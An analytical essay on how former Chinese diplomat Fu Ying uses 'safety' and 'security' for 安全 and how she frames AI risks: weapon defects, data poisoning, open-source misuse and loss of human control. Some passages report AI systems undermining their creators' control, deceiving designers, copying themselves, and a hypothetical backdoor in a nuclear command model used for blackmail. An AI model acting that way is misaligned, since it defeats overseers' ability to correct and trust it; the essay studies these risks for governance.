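# Fu Ying on AI "security" and "safety" and the kinds of AI risk

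## What does 安全 mean, and how does Fu Ying use it?

Fu Ying (傅莹) is a former Chinese diplomat who has spoken and written about artificial intelligence since at least 2019. She was vice minister of foreign affairs, chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress, and ambassador to the United Kingdom, Australia and the Philippines, according to the author's note to Fu's *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, an essay published in the journal *Horizons* no earlier than September 2025. She is the founding chair of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In October 2019 CISS began an unofficial, or "Track II", dialogue on AI and national security with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China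 and the U.S* (2026) reports 14 rounds of the dialogue. Besides the *Horizons* essay, three of Fu's texts are relevant to her choice of words: remarks at the New Economy Forum in Beijing in November 2019; her half of Fu and Allen's *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020), written for *Noema* magazine with John Allen, then president of Brookings; and remarks at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025.

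The English word for what Fu wants to protect is "security" in the 2020 essay and "safety" in Paris. Chinese has a single word for both, 安全 (anquan), so the change could come from Fu herself, the occasion, or whoever translated her words.

### Two English words and one Chinese word

Engineers distinguish safety from security by the source of the harm. Zhao Xingyu, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, reviews the standards in *此安全非彼安全* (2026; English title "Not All anquan Is the Same"). Safety is freedom from intolerable risk, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The usual sources of that risk are breakdowns, design flaws, poor performance and operators' mistakes. Security is protection against people such as attackers, malicious insiders and those who gain access without permission. Zhao borrows a rule of thumb from the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby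 that safety concerns what a system may do to its surroundings, and security what the surroundings may do to the system. For example, it is a safety problem when a car's perception software has no fault but puts people at risk because it performs badly in some conditions, and a security problem when someone poisons the data behind it. The two often overlap, as when a cyberattack disables a train's brakes.

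Diplomats also use "security" to mean the protection of states, as in "national security" or "the Security Council". The word has this meaning in the name of Fu's centre, and neither of the engineers' definitions covers it.

People who work on AI don't strictly follow the engineers' distinction either. In Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024), "AI safety" means human control over AI, while "AI security" includes cybersecurity and the policing of content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) calls the terms fuzzy around the world. But the choice between them can matter politically. Zhao opens with the example of the British government's AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, with national security and criminal misuse at the centre of its work. The change came within a week of Fu's appearance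 in Paris.

Chinese distinguishes safety from security mainly in compounds that specialists recognise, such as 功能安全 ("functional safety"), 网络安全 ("cybersecurity") and 数据安全 ("data security"). But 人工智能安全 can mean either "AI safety" or "AI security", and only the context shows which is intended. Zhao says that Chinese researchers have to explain the difference each time because they lack a settled term, not that they fail to see it. Zhao proposes keeping 安全 for safety and using 安保, a word already used for guarding people and premises, for security, while leaving the names of existing laws and standards unchanged. Since this was still a proposal in 2026, Fu had no accepted pair of Chinese words to choose from in 2019 or 2025.

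Translators still have to choose between "safety" and "security" or use both. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Sixth Tone that it is sometimes unclear whether 安全 means safety or security in a Chinese policy document or industry paper. In his newsletter, ChinAI, he gives the title of one Chinese government-linked report as "AI Safety/Security Governance".

### "Security" in 2019 and 2020

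Fu's 2019 remarks, which CISS posted in Chinese and English on one page as *傅莹在创新经济论坛上关于人工智能的发言* (2020), use both English words for 安全. When she lists eight principles that a Chinese government committee had issued for AI, 安全可控 is "security and controllability" in English. When she closes by calling for common rules, 安全、可靠、负责任的人工智能 is "safe, reliable and responsible AI". Both passages are about the conduct of AI systems, and nothing in the argument requires a different word. In the *Horizons* essay, the government's principle is "safety and controllability". Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, attribute a separate set of AI principles to work that Fu led in 2019, and they also use a slash, writing that AI should be "safe/secure and controllable".

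The English of the 2019 page is full of misspellings ("concreat", "theary"), and CISS describes it as coming from Fu's notes, so it is probably closer to her own wording than a professional translation would be. If so, she herself used "security" and "safe" without marking a difference.

In the same remarks, Fu asked that "proper translation" accompany major Chinese documents. She blamed part of the American fear of Chinese AI on a misreading of the government's 2017 development plan. She said China wanted to become one of the world's centres of AI innovation and had never aimed to be the only one. Although she objected to "a" centre being read as "the" centre, she made no similar complaint about the translation of 安全.

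The *Noema* essay grew out of three rounds of talks on military AI, and Fu's half is about weapons. She uses "security" throughout, as in "AI security governance", "international norms on AI security", "public security" and "global security". Neither her half nor Allen's contains the words "safe" or "safety". Fu, a Chinese diplomat, and Allen, an American general, were both writing about weapons and used the usual vocabulary of their professions, so little can be inferred about Fu from the word alone.

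Fu's heading on the "military and security challenges" of AI covers both unintended technical defects, which an engineer would call safety problems, and the deliberate contamination of training data by another country. A later passage says that "the security of AI data must be guaranteed" and goes on to ask for accurate labelling. English speakers would not normally call a mislabelled image a breach of data security. The passage is easier to understand if Fu had the Chinese term 数据安全 in mind, with 安全 meaning both safety and security, although the essay appeared in English and she may have drafted it in English.

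### The Paris remarks side by side

Fu sat on a panel in Paris with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, and Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The Tony Blair Institute hosted the event and named the session "Advancing the Science of AI Safety". CISS published Chinese and English accounts on 15 February as *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025). Three days earlier, the *South China Morning Post* had published its own edited English version, Fu's *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025). None of these is a transcript, and CISS dates the panel to 10 February while the newspaper dates it to 9 February. CISS compiled its account from her speech and her conversations at the summit. It does not specify which language came first, so the Chinese passages below correspond to the English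 ones but are not necessarily the originals.

| Chinese account | Close rendering | Tsinghua CISS, English | *South China Morning Post* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 对AI风险的关注 | concern about AI risk | "the safety issue" | "concern about AI safety" |
| 在认识层面基本同步 | broadly in step in their understanding | "broadly aligned in their thinking on AI safety issues" | "broadly aligned in their thinking on AI safety" |
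| 安全漏洞 | 安全 vulnerabilities | "safety vulnerabilities" | "safety vulnerabilities" |
| 安全担忧 | 安全 worries | "more concerning" | "more concerning" |
| 发展与安全研究网络 | development and 安全 research network | "Safety and Development Network" | "Safety and Development Network" |
| AGI风险 | risks of artificial general intelligence | "AGI risks" | "risks of generative AI" |

The word "security" occurs in neither English version, while "safety" appears in places where the Chinese has no 安全. The most important is the sentence in which Fu divides Chinese concerns into two levels, the application of the technology and its development. In Chinese these are concerns about AI 风险, "risk", but in English people "look at the safety issue on two levels". Anyone who quotes the English as her division of AI safety is therefore relying on a word that the Chinese lacks. However, when Fu adds geopolitical interference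 as a third level of concern, the Chinese term is AI安全. She, or the colleague who compiled the text, switches from risk to 安全 within the same list, which suggests that the two words were nearly interchangeable for this purpose. The English version from CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster, also uses both, with "AI safety" in one paragraph and "AI-borne risks" in the next.

The translation of 安全漏洞 is the clearest case of an English word that does not fit. Fu was defending open-source AI, in which developers publish a model for others to run and inspect. She argued that openness helps people find and repair 漏洞, "holes". In computing, a hole is a weakness that an attacker can use, and Zhao lists vulnerabilities under security. English speakers would ordinarily write "security vulnerabilities", but both English versions have "safety vulnerabilities", even the one that newspaper editors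 handled. The phrase would be defensible if Fu meant faults of every kind, including dangerous behaviour by the model. The Chinese permits that reading but does not require it. In the next sentence, on the opaque models of large companies, the Chinese has 安全担忧, worries about 安全, while the English omits the noun and describes the opacity simply as "more concerning".

The last row of the table shows the risk of relying heavily on any single English word. Artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with the breadth of human ability, differs from generative AI, the chatbots and image generators already in use. In CISS's version, Fu discusses artificial general intelligence in both languages. The newspaper's version has generative AI instead, most likely because an editor expanded the abbreviation wrongly.

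### A network instead of an institute

The organisers also asked Fu why China had no AI Safety Institute like those that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up to study the risks of advanced models. She replied that China now had an equivalent, a network established with government support. Many Chinese ministries, research bodies and companies already worked on the problem, she said, and a network, unlike a single institute, would let them all take part, share knowledge, build capacity and join international dialogue.

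Singer and colleagues give a more practical explanation, which is compatible with hers. In 2024, several groups were competing to become China's institute, and some had put up websites that claimed to represent it. Forming a coalition meant the government did not have to choose between them. The coalition includes Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research bodies under the industry ministry. Its main work is to represent China in talks abroad, and it also advises the government. As of June 2025, unlike the British and American institutes, it showed no sign of testing advanced models itself, though some of its members ran such tests independently. Fu's word "equivalent" is fair for its diplomatic role but overstates the similarity in its other work. She does not appear on the coalition's website, though Singer and colleagues judge her to be closely connected with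 it.

Its Chinese name is 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally "China AI development and 安全 research network". In September 2024 Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide at the United Nations with a nearly literal English translation, "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". By the time Fu spoke in Paris, the English name put safety first and had dropped "research". The body settled on the English name China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Fu uses in her *Horizons* essay, but its Chinese name still puts development first.

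The reversal was therefore not Fu's personal choice. "Safety" was also one of several possible translations, as 发展 and 安全 are often paired in Chinese policy and official translators have often rendered the pair differently. The phrase 发展和安全并重 in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议* is "equal emphasis on development and security" in the official English text, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The government's English has also varied. ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* notes that the official English version of one Chinese document on AI governance has "security" where earlier statements had "safety". The founders of a body intended as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes had an obvious reason to prefer "safety" and to put it first.

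### Speaker, occasion or translator

The order in which the English words appear does not support the idea that Fu first treated AI as a security problem and later came to see it as a safety problem. "Safe, reliable and responsible AI" appears in the 2019 remarks, a year before the essay that uses only "security". The work she began also continued to use "security" after that essay. *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), Tsinghua CISS's interim report on the talks with Brookings, still describes their subject as "AI security governance".

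The occasion explains far more. In 2020 Fu was reporting on talks about weapons, alongside a retired general. In Paris the hosts had put "AI safety" in the session title, and she was asked about safety institutes. The *Horizons* essay is a useful check because it covers both kinds of subject. In it, Fu writes of "safety and controllability" as a principle for AI systems and "balancing development and safety" as an aim of Chinese regulation, but uses "strategic security risks" and "international security" when she discusses weapons and rival powers. The split is not perfect. Paraphrasing a letter by Xi Jinping, she lists "law, security, employment, and moral ethics" among the areas in which AI raises new challenges, and "security" there could mean several things.

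Fu's English follows a convention that many Chinese officials and scholars share. In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), for example, the law professor Li Qiang quotes a Chinese government framework in both Chinese and English. The English translates 安全 as "safe" when the subject is AI technology and as "security" when the subject is peace between regions of the world.

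Translators' and editors' choices can explain some of the details. "Safety vulnerabilities" looks like their work, or that of someone who always translated 安全 as "safety". These choices cannot explain the general pattern unless the same person handled the texts for *Noema*, CISS and *Horizons* over five years.

By 2025 Fu was using AI安全 as the name of the subject, though she had not moved from one meaning of 安全 to the other. In her 2019 remarks, 安全 occurs only in the two phrases about safe and controllable AI, and her subject is technology, rules and relations with the United States. She later even described a 2019 meeting with Henry Kissinger and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as an "AI安全 roundtable". This was probably the New Economy Forum session, which was titled "Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity" at the time. The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain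 took place in 2023, and the first safety institutes were also set up between 2019 and 2025. Fu appears to have adopted the name that people in the field were using by then.

Fu does not define safety against security in any of these texts, Chinese or English, so any distinction has to be inferred from her usage. The dialogue she helped to start has not supplied one either. The American and Chinese teams drew up parallel glossaries so that each side would know what the other meant. The American one, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), has entries for loss of control and two sorts of escalation, but after two rounds of additions it still has none for "safety" or "security". Fu's use of "safety" in English therefore does not show that she is excluding attackers. In Paris, she wanted open-source developers to find the kind of holes that attackers look for.

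## How does she describe technical failure, misuse and military escalation?

Fu has written about technical failure, misuse, military escalation and loss of human control, but she does not list the four together in her 2019 forum remarks, the *Noema* essay, the Paris remarks or the *Horizons* essay. *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity* (2019), the edited English version of the forum remarks, mentions only "technology risks" in general. Her main question there was whether China and the United States would avoid these risks together or use the technology to hurt each other. The levels of concern she described in Paris do not separate accidents from misuse, since a faulty diagnostic system and a swindler's chatbot would both fall under the application of the technology. The *Horizons* essay has a longer list of risks, but most of it comes from the book Fu was reviewing, *The Age of AI*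 by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher.

Two of the four risks, loss of control and misuse, do appear together in the Venice statement, which Fu signed. It came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists draft joint statements. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, names her as a signatory of the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. The Venice statement, as quoted by the news site Futurism, warns about "loss of human control or malicious use". The Beijing statement had already drawn red lines around weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Because these joint texts have many signatories, they are weak evidence of how Fu herself would divide the subject.

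The four-part grouping is therefore an interpretation drawn from these texts, in which she sorts the risks differently each time. She published other articles on AI in Chinese in 2019 and 2020, which may include an explicit list.

### Three dangers of AI weapons

Fu gives her most detailed account of what can go wrong in her half of the 2020 article she wrote with Allen. She names three "challenges", all military.

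One problem Fu described is that AI has "inherent technical defects" that may prevent an attacker from limiting the range of a strike. She said an AI weapon must distinguish military targets from civilian ones and avoid excessive harm to civilians even when the target is military. For example, a weapon could correctly identify an army truck but also destroy the apartment block next to it. Fu was unsure whether existing AI could meet both requirements, and she warned that the extra damage could escalate the conflict.

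Another challenge is that machine-learning systems need a lot of data. Developers cannot yet keep all bias out of algorithms and training sets, so a system may give commanders wrong recommendations. In the same paragraph, Fu discusses deliberate contamination of the data by another country.

She calls the difficulty of human–machine collaboration the "ultimate challenge". She argues that reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), deep learning (neural networks learning from examples) and expert systems (following rules that people write) cannot accurately reflect human intuition, emotion, responsibility or values. In battle, the machine's lack of common sense and the difficulty of interpreting its reasoning can make a conflict more dangerous and even escalate an international crisis. Fu wrote this two years before ChatGPT, and her point about common sense has dated more than her point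 about responsibility, which doesn't depend on how capable the machine is. She returns to responsibility in the *Horizons* essay, where, partly paraphrasing the book, she writes that AI "does not reflect, fear, or forgive" and that it is therefore dangerous to leave some risky decisions to it.

Fu treats escalation as a possible result of technical defects and of poor collaboration between people and machines, rather than as one of the three challenges in its own right.

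### From contaminated data to troop movements

In a one-sentence example of contaminated data, Fu describes another country tampering with the data from which a reconnaissance system learns. Such a system typically learns to recognise objects from labelled images, so an attacker can teach it to make mistakes by inserting false examples or changing the labels. Allen is more specific about the result, saying that the system might mistake civilian targets for military ones, or the reverse.

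The system can run as usual when the army starts using it and still misidentify lorries as missile launchers, for example. Commanders who believe its report misjudge the situation and move their forces. Fu's sentence ends with these "arbitrary military deployments". She leaves readers to infer the further step needed for escalation, in which a neighbouring state sees troops moving for no reason it can identify and mobilises its own.

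A hostile act has thus caused a technical failure, which has brought two states closer to a conflict that neither may have intended. By the engineers' rule of thumb, the tampering is a security problem and the false report is a safety problem, although both are part of the same event. "Misuse" is an awkward word for the tampering, because the hostile country is damaging another country's AI and may not be using any of its own. Fu's colleague Li Qiang, the law professor who also contributed to the CISS glossary, nevertheless includes data poisoning among the methods of misuse in CISS's *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), a collection of essays on how non-state actors might misuse AI.

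Fu says that biased data can also lead to wrong recommendations. A careless labeller could produce the same phantom missile launchers as a saboteur, and the commander cannot tell from the report which of them is responsible. In a crisis this could matter a great deal, because a government has a reason to retaliate if it suspects sabotage but not if it finds its own mistake.

### Remedies short of a ban

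Some experts want a total ban on weapons that can find and kill people autonomously, because they believe machines should not have power over human life. Fu objects on practical grounds, without disputing the moral argument. She says a global consensus would be hard to reach, any negotiations would drag on, and at the current pace of development "militarization is all but inevitable". She thinks it "may be more viable" to hold AI weapons to existing international law and build further rules around it.

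Fu wants to limit the targets and effects of strikes to prevent excessive damage. Participants in the talks with the Americans considered "off-limits areas", and in the *Horizons* essay she gives nuclear power plants and large dams as examples of what the joint project is meant to protect. She also cites the United Nations Charter to argue that force used in self-defence must be proportionate to the attack or threat. Unlike more accurate target recognition, a cap on damage still helps when the machine has chosen the wrong target.

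She wants rules for data at every stage from collection to monitoring. Armies should gather training data lawfully and in sufficient quantity, label it accurately and watch for contamination. These are mostly precautions for the country that owns the system. In his half, Allen asks whether states should also agree not to corrupt each other's training data. Fu comes close to this idea when she says the talks discussed restraint in "the abuse of AI data in military usage", but she doesn't develop it.

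Fu wants people to stay in charge because human–machine collaboration has limits. She reports that the Chinese experts wanted a threshold for human involvement, because a weapons platform can hardly judge whether an attack is necessary and proportionate. The Chinese side also proposed grading weapons by their autonomy, for example on five levels: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. Engineers use the last four names for self-driving cars. With such a scale, negotiators could discuss what people must do at each level instead of arguing over whether a weapon is "autonomous". But Fu does not define the levels or say which ones states should forbid.

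The scale would also not help with the contaminated reconnaissance system. In that example people make all the decisions, but they decide wrongly because they trust a false report. Human command protects less well against a machine that supplies bad information than against one that acts on it, so Fu's data rules are also necessary.

Fu also says countries should prohibit decision-support systems "that are not cognizant of responsibility or risk", a proposal that is hard to interpret. She has just said that no current approach to AI can accurately reflect responsibility, so taken literally, the proposal would ban every decision-support system, which is stricter than anything else in the essay. She probably meant systems whose designers had made no provision for responsibility or risk.

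Fu's best argument that governments that would not agree to a ban would agree to any of this is that they have already accepted the underlying law. Checking whether they comply would be harder. In her summary of *The Age of AI*, Kissinger and his co-authors point out that people can develop AI programs on any networked computer, without the physical traces that weapons factories leave. An inspector would have as much trouble confirming a weapon's level of autonomy, or the quality of its training data, as confirming that a banned weapon did not exist.

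Allen's list of concerns, which he says the American and Chinese teams shared, overlaps heavily with Fu's. It includes AI that fails in unexpected or poorly understood ways, civilian casualties, and the spread of AI weapons to non-state actors. Its main addition is that AI systems may act so fast that a conflict escalates before anyone can stop it. Fu attributes escalation to excessive damage and the machine's poor understanding, and never mentions speed. Allen also reports agreement on more testing and on research into AI whose reasoning people can follow. Fu complains about poor interpretability but proposes neither remedy. Fu and Allen agree on human oversight, and Allen notes that the shared views are the experts' and not necessarily their governments'.

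### Hackers and open-source models

Fu says very little in her 2020 essay about deliberate misuse by people outside government. She writes that AI spreads easily and "may end up in the hands of hackers" who endanger public security. The only remedy she mentions near this passage is public education about the need for military restraint, and she does not explain how that would stop a hacker. She covers a wider range of misuse in the *Horizons* essay, where she says that Chinese regulation aims to prevent "systematic abuse in the nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile domains", though she is describing government policy there, not giving her own analysis.

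Fu discusses misuse most fully in her article for the *South China Morning Post*, where she recounts an exchange with Yoshua Bengio in Paris. Bengio had reservations about open-source AI because bad actors could misuse it. Fu replied that openness fits a Chinese belief in developing AI for people's benefit. She conceded that it carries risks, but said that it also allows weaknesses to be fixed faster and that the opacity of some large companies' models worried her more. By her account, Bengio acknowledged that open-source architecture makes potential problems easier to identify. In the *Horizons* essay, she adds that open-source models help restrain monopolies.

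Fu's and Bengio's arguments are about different dangers. Fu's is strongest on faults, since more people can inspect an open model and report what is wrong with it. Bengio is concerned about a model that works well for someone with bad intentions. Finding a weakness quickly doesn't help much in that case, because an attacker who has already downloaded the model can keep the old version or remove its safeguards. Bengio could therefore accept Fu's point without giving up his own, which Fu says he did.

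Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, addresses the same dispute in her essay for the centre's 2026 collection. She accepts much of the case against openness: users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, its developers can no longer see how people use it, and dangerous abilities can spread before regulators are ready. Closed models allow central safeguards, but they concentrate power in a few companies and do not eliminate misuse. Xiao therefore wants developers to base the choice on each model's capabilities. They could release general reasoning or coding tools openly, and restrict models with a proven ability to assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or with advanced deception. Her proposal keeps Fu's objection to monopoly and also acts on Bengio's objection.

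Xiao's evidence supports judging models by what they can do. She cites a December 2025 report from the research organisation RAND, whose researchers questioned three 2024 models about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. All three gave fairly accurate technical guidance. Llama 3.1 405B was open and the other two were closed, so keeping a model closed had not by itself prevented the problem. The test assessed the advice but did not check whether a novice could carry it out. Xiao acknowledges that evidence of actual misuse by non-state actors is still at an early stage, although AI companies have found attackers using their tools in real cyberattacks. Her list of areas for misuse includes weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, disinformation, and autonomous or semi-autonomous systems.

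Sun Chenghao, a CISS researcher, examines terrorism in the same collection. He describes terrorists' use of language models as scattered and experimental so far. One of his examples is an AI-generated newsreader that supporters of Islamic State's Khorasan branch circulated after the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024. Sun wants developers of open-source models to remain responsible for them after release, and he wants multilateral export controls on highly capable models. He sees some value in a 2025 American rule on exports of advanced chips and model weights because it could keep unidentified users away from powerful models, but he thinks such rules mainly serve technological competition. Fu, by contrast, describes American restrictions only as attempts to block China's progress.

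Another contributor, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, describes a danger similar to Fu's contaminated-data example, but with a non-state group instead of a hostile country. The group plants a back door in an AI model inside a nuclear command system and uses its partial control to blackmail a government. Lu also warns that such groups could stage false-flag operations, since investigators often cannot trace an AI system's output to whoever is behind it. If a government blamed a rival state for one of these operations, misuse by a small group could turn into a military crisis.

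Concern about misuse has become more urgent since the Paris panel. In 2026 Bengio and other scientists signed a new IDAIS statement, warning that non-state actors with little technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Fu's argument that openness speeds up repairs is still relevant to defence, but defenders would have to install the repairs before attackers exploited the weaknesses.

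### A misidentified ship

CISS has also continued the work on military accidents. Between 2024 and 2025 it held four meetings of Chinese and European experts with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva. CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes China–Europe Track II Dialogue* (2026) divides the risks they discussed into four groups:

- technical vulnerabilities, such as bias, opacity and data poisoning;
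- human factors, such as excessive trust in a machine's recommendations;
- operational risks, including malfunctions and deepfakes;
- strategic instability, including a lower threshold for using force.

These four categories differ from those in the four-part grouping. Non-state misuse and loss of control have no category of their own, and problems in any of the four could lead to escalation. As in Fu's 2020 essay, bias and hostile contamination of data appear together. Besides sharing Fu's concern that machines lack human judgement, these experts worried that people would stop using their own, which is closer to what goes wrong in her reconnaissance example.

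In one scenario from the meetings, which resembles that example but has no saboteur, a military decision-support system misidentifies a civilian vessel. The experts traced the danger to poor training data, bias and automated decision-making, and to the lack of standard procedures for agencies and countries to communicate after an incident. Better data would make the mistake less likely, and reliable communication could keep it from leading to a confrontation.

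The experts also addressed Allen's concern about speed. They recommended slowing AI-assisted decisions at critical stages so that people have time to judge and intervene, but acknowledged that an emergency may not allow this. They also proposed exchanging information about technical vulnerabilities and communicating promptly about incidents. Xiao, in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, suggests similar communication between China and the United States about major AI incidents.

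The English and Chinese versions of the summary differ on how far the Chinese and European experts agreed on the risks. The English version says that they "identified a common set of risks", under a heading about shared understanding. CISS's Chinese version of June 2026 says only that they "discussed" (探讨) the risks, and its heading does not call the understanding shared. Both versions record firm agreement that the risks are urgent and that the dialogue should continue.

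## What does she say about loss of control?

Fu spoke most directly about losing control of AI in a reply she remembers giving Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt in Beijing in 2019, after they had talked about their fears for the future. She retold the story in Paris in 2025. In the version Tsinghua CISS published afterward, she answered that people would find a way to keep AI under control if the United States and China worked together with the rest of humanity. But if countries remained at odds and even used advanced AI against each other, she said, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand."

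Fu's claim sounds stronger in a news report from Paris than in CISS's Chinese account. Zhao Ziwen, in *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together* (2025), quotes her as saying that the two countries "can always find a way to control the machine" and that otherwise the probability of the machine winning "will be high". In CISS's account, she says humanity "should be able" to control the machines and that conflict would increase their chance of winning, but she does not call that chance high.

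It is unclear whether Fu used these words in 2019. Her notes for the New Economy Forum panel with Kissinger and Schmidt contain no line about machines winning, and neither does an edited version, CISS's *Why The US Should Join China in Future-Proofing AI Technology* (2020). She may have said it in the discussion that followed or at another meeting, and her newspaper article connects the exchange with a different event, the China Development Forum. In the 2019 notes she called superintelligent AI a distant prospect, and the danger she described was that each country would use technology to hurt the other. In the 2025 retelling, the machines are a third party that can beat both. If hindsight shaped the wording, her concern about control probably grew in the years between.

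### The premises of her argument

Fu fits several premises into two sentences:

1. AI could become so capable that people might fail to control it.
2. People can find a way to control it if they pool their efforts.
3. Pooling their efforts requires China and the United States to cooperate.
4. Hostility between states prevents this, and using AI against each other makes failure likelier still.

She concludes that human control depends on relations between states.

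In 2019 Fu said that China and the United States had a greater duty to think ahead because the Americans led in AI innovation and the Chinese were applying it rapidly on a large scale. The weakest premise in her argument is that cooperation would be enough to control AI. She doesn't say how AI could be controlled, or why that must be possible.

Fu also doesn't explain why rivalry would make humans more likely to lose control of AI. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University who had briefed China's Politburo on AI, came closer to an explanation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter on AI safety in China, Zheng warned that deploying AI faster might give a company or country a temporary strategic advantage but would probably weaken human oversight and make the systems harder to explain. A government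 afraid of falling behind might accept that trade-off. With this step added, Fu's argument covers a problem that a purely technical account would miss, which is that a good safety method protects nobody if governments think using it would put them too far behind.

States may need less goodwill than Fu implies, judging by the precedent she chose in 2019. She recalled that the United States and the Soviet Union went through many crises before they agreed on some self-restraint, and asked whether the world needed a bigger crisis this time. The two countries were still enemies when they made those agreements. Dong Ting, Fu's colleague at CISS, makes a related point in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Dong thinks it is a mistake to rebuild trust first and cooperate afterwards, because the problem lies in the structure of the rivalry. A safety pledge that outsiders could not verify would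 do little to reassure Washington, for example. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report published in Washington by the think tank Center for American Progress, also says the two governments could protect human control through dialogue while they continue to compete. If so, control depends more on arrangements that each side can check than on friendly relations.

Fu does not discuss how a machine would escape control. Two governments on excellent terms could still approve a system that misled its developers, and a laboratory could lose control of its own model without any foreign rival. In 2024 she signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which addresses such failures. Its signatories want no AI system to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, or to increase its own power unduly. They also rule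 out systems that can consistently mislead designers or regulators about how likely or able they are to cross the other red lines. The Shanghai statement of 2025, which she also signed, adds that some existing systems have shown an ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control.

Fu has therefore endorsed descriptions of how control could fail, but she doesn't use them in her Paris remarks or the *Horizons* essay. This may be because governance experts and scientists have different roles. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists her among the governance experts at the Shanghai meeting, who contributed their knowledge of international cooperation while the scientists discussed deception by AI.

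### The levels of concern in Paris

When asked in Paris how the Chinese saw the risks of AI, Fu described two levels of concern, application and development. She also raised the issue of geopolitical interference when the conversation turned to the United States.

On the application of AI, she said that it was already used in finance, city management, health care and scientific research, and that regulation and technical remedies were urgently needed. She added that the Chinese government had drawn on its experience of regulating the internet to issue rules for AI, trying to balance innovation against risk, and that companies specialising in AI safety had appeared.

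Under the heading of development, she spoke about the risks of future systems, including artificial general intelligence, but mostly listed what China had done abroad. China had published its Global AI Governance Initiative, signed the Bletchley Declaration and sponsored a United Nations resolution on building countries' capacity in AI, which largely concerns access to the technology. On artificial general intelligence, she said only that China paid close attention to the discussion and that its scientists broadly agreed with their foreign colleagues. Her newspaper article calls this level "future AI risks and international cooperation", which groups the risks with a response to them. She also singled out a passage in Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* about how the path ahead depends on the decisions of societies and governments, a point she also emphasized in her reply to Kissinger.

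Fu argued that geopolitical interference is a safety concern because it makes it harder for the United States and China to combine their strengths in AI. American companies lead in the "virtual world" of advanced models, she said, and China leads in applying AI in the real one. She said that combining these strengths would be the best path to safe and responsible AI, but that American efforts to block China's technological progress had poisoned the atmosphere. She did not consider that the combination might also speed up AI development and leave less time to make it safe, or that an American official might defend those efforts as a way to keep powerful AI from a rival's armed forces.

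The four-part grouping sorts risks by what causes the harm, while Fu sorts them by the stage at which they arise and adds a political condition that makes them harder to manage. Loss of control could belong to either stage. A model might copy itself to outside computers while its developers were still testing it, or a city might hand its power grid to a system that operators could no longer override. Military escalation has no clear place in her scheme. She did not mention weapons under application, and came closest to the subject when she spoke of countries using AI against each other.

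Sorting risks by stage helps a government decide who should act, for example by assigning products already on the market to regulators and systems that don't exist yet to scientists and diplomats. It is less useful for choosing between better testing and better policing, because the application stage covers both accidents and misuse.

### What belongs to Fu in the *Horizons* essay

Fu writes at greater length about the limits of machine judgement in the *Horizons* essay, though much of the analysis comes from *The Age of AI*. Some of the essay seems older than its publication date. It mentions a Chinese document from September 2025, but its latest dated American event is a May 2023 meeting, which she introduces with "more recently".

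The concern about opacity comes from the book. AI can reach a correct conclusion without showing its reasoning, and the authors fear a future that AI has shaped and people no longer fully understand. They also warn that reliance on AI could turn into "unchecked delegation". If AI operates at the level of strategic decisions in ways beyond human reason, they add, people might be unable to see how it is acting or what will follow. According to Fu, they also say that AI lacks common sense, judges rigidly from data, cannot correct itself and may amplify human bias. She gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut down in 2016 after it began repeating hate speech from the internet.

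It is less clear whether the argument about moral judgement is Fu's or the authors'. The authors cite Homer's *Iliad* and Picasso's *Guernica*, and Fu draws from these works the lesson that people who have suffered in war can reflect on it and try to prevent another. She writes, without attributing the point to the authors, that AI can follow rules and optimise outcomes but cannot experience the "moral reckoning" that leads people to reject war. She probably holds this view herself, since it is close to what she wrote about responsibility in 2020.

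Fu attributes the idea that AI might one day control people to Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist formerly at Google, not to the book. She mentions it alongside Kissinger's belief that humanity's future remains full of potential if people draw clear boundaries and put reason above fear. She doesn't say whether she thinks Hinton is right.

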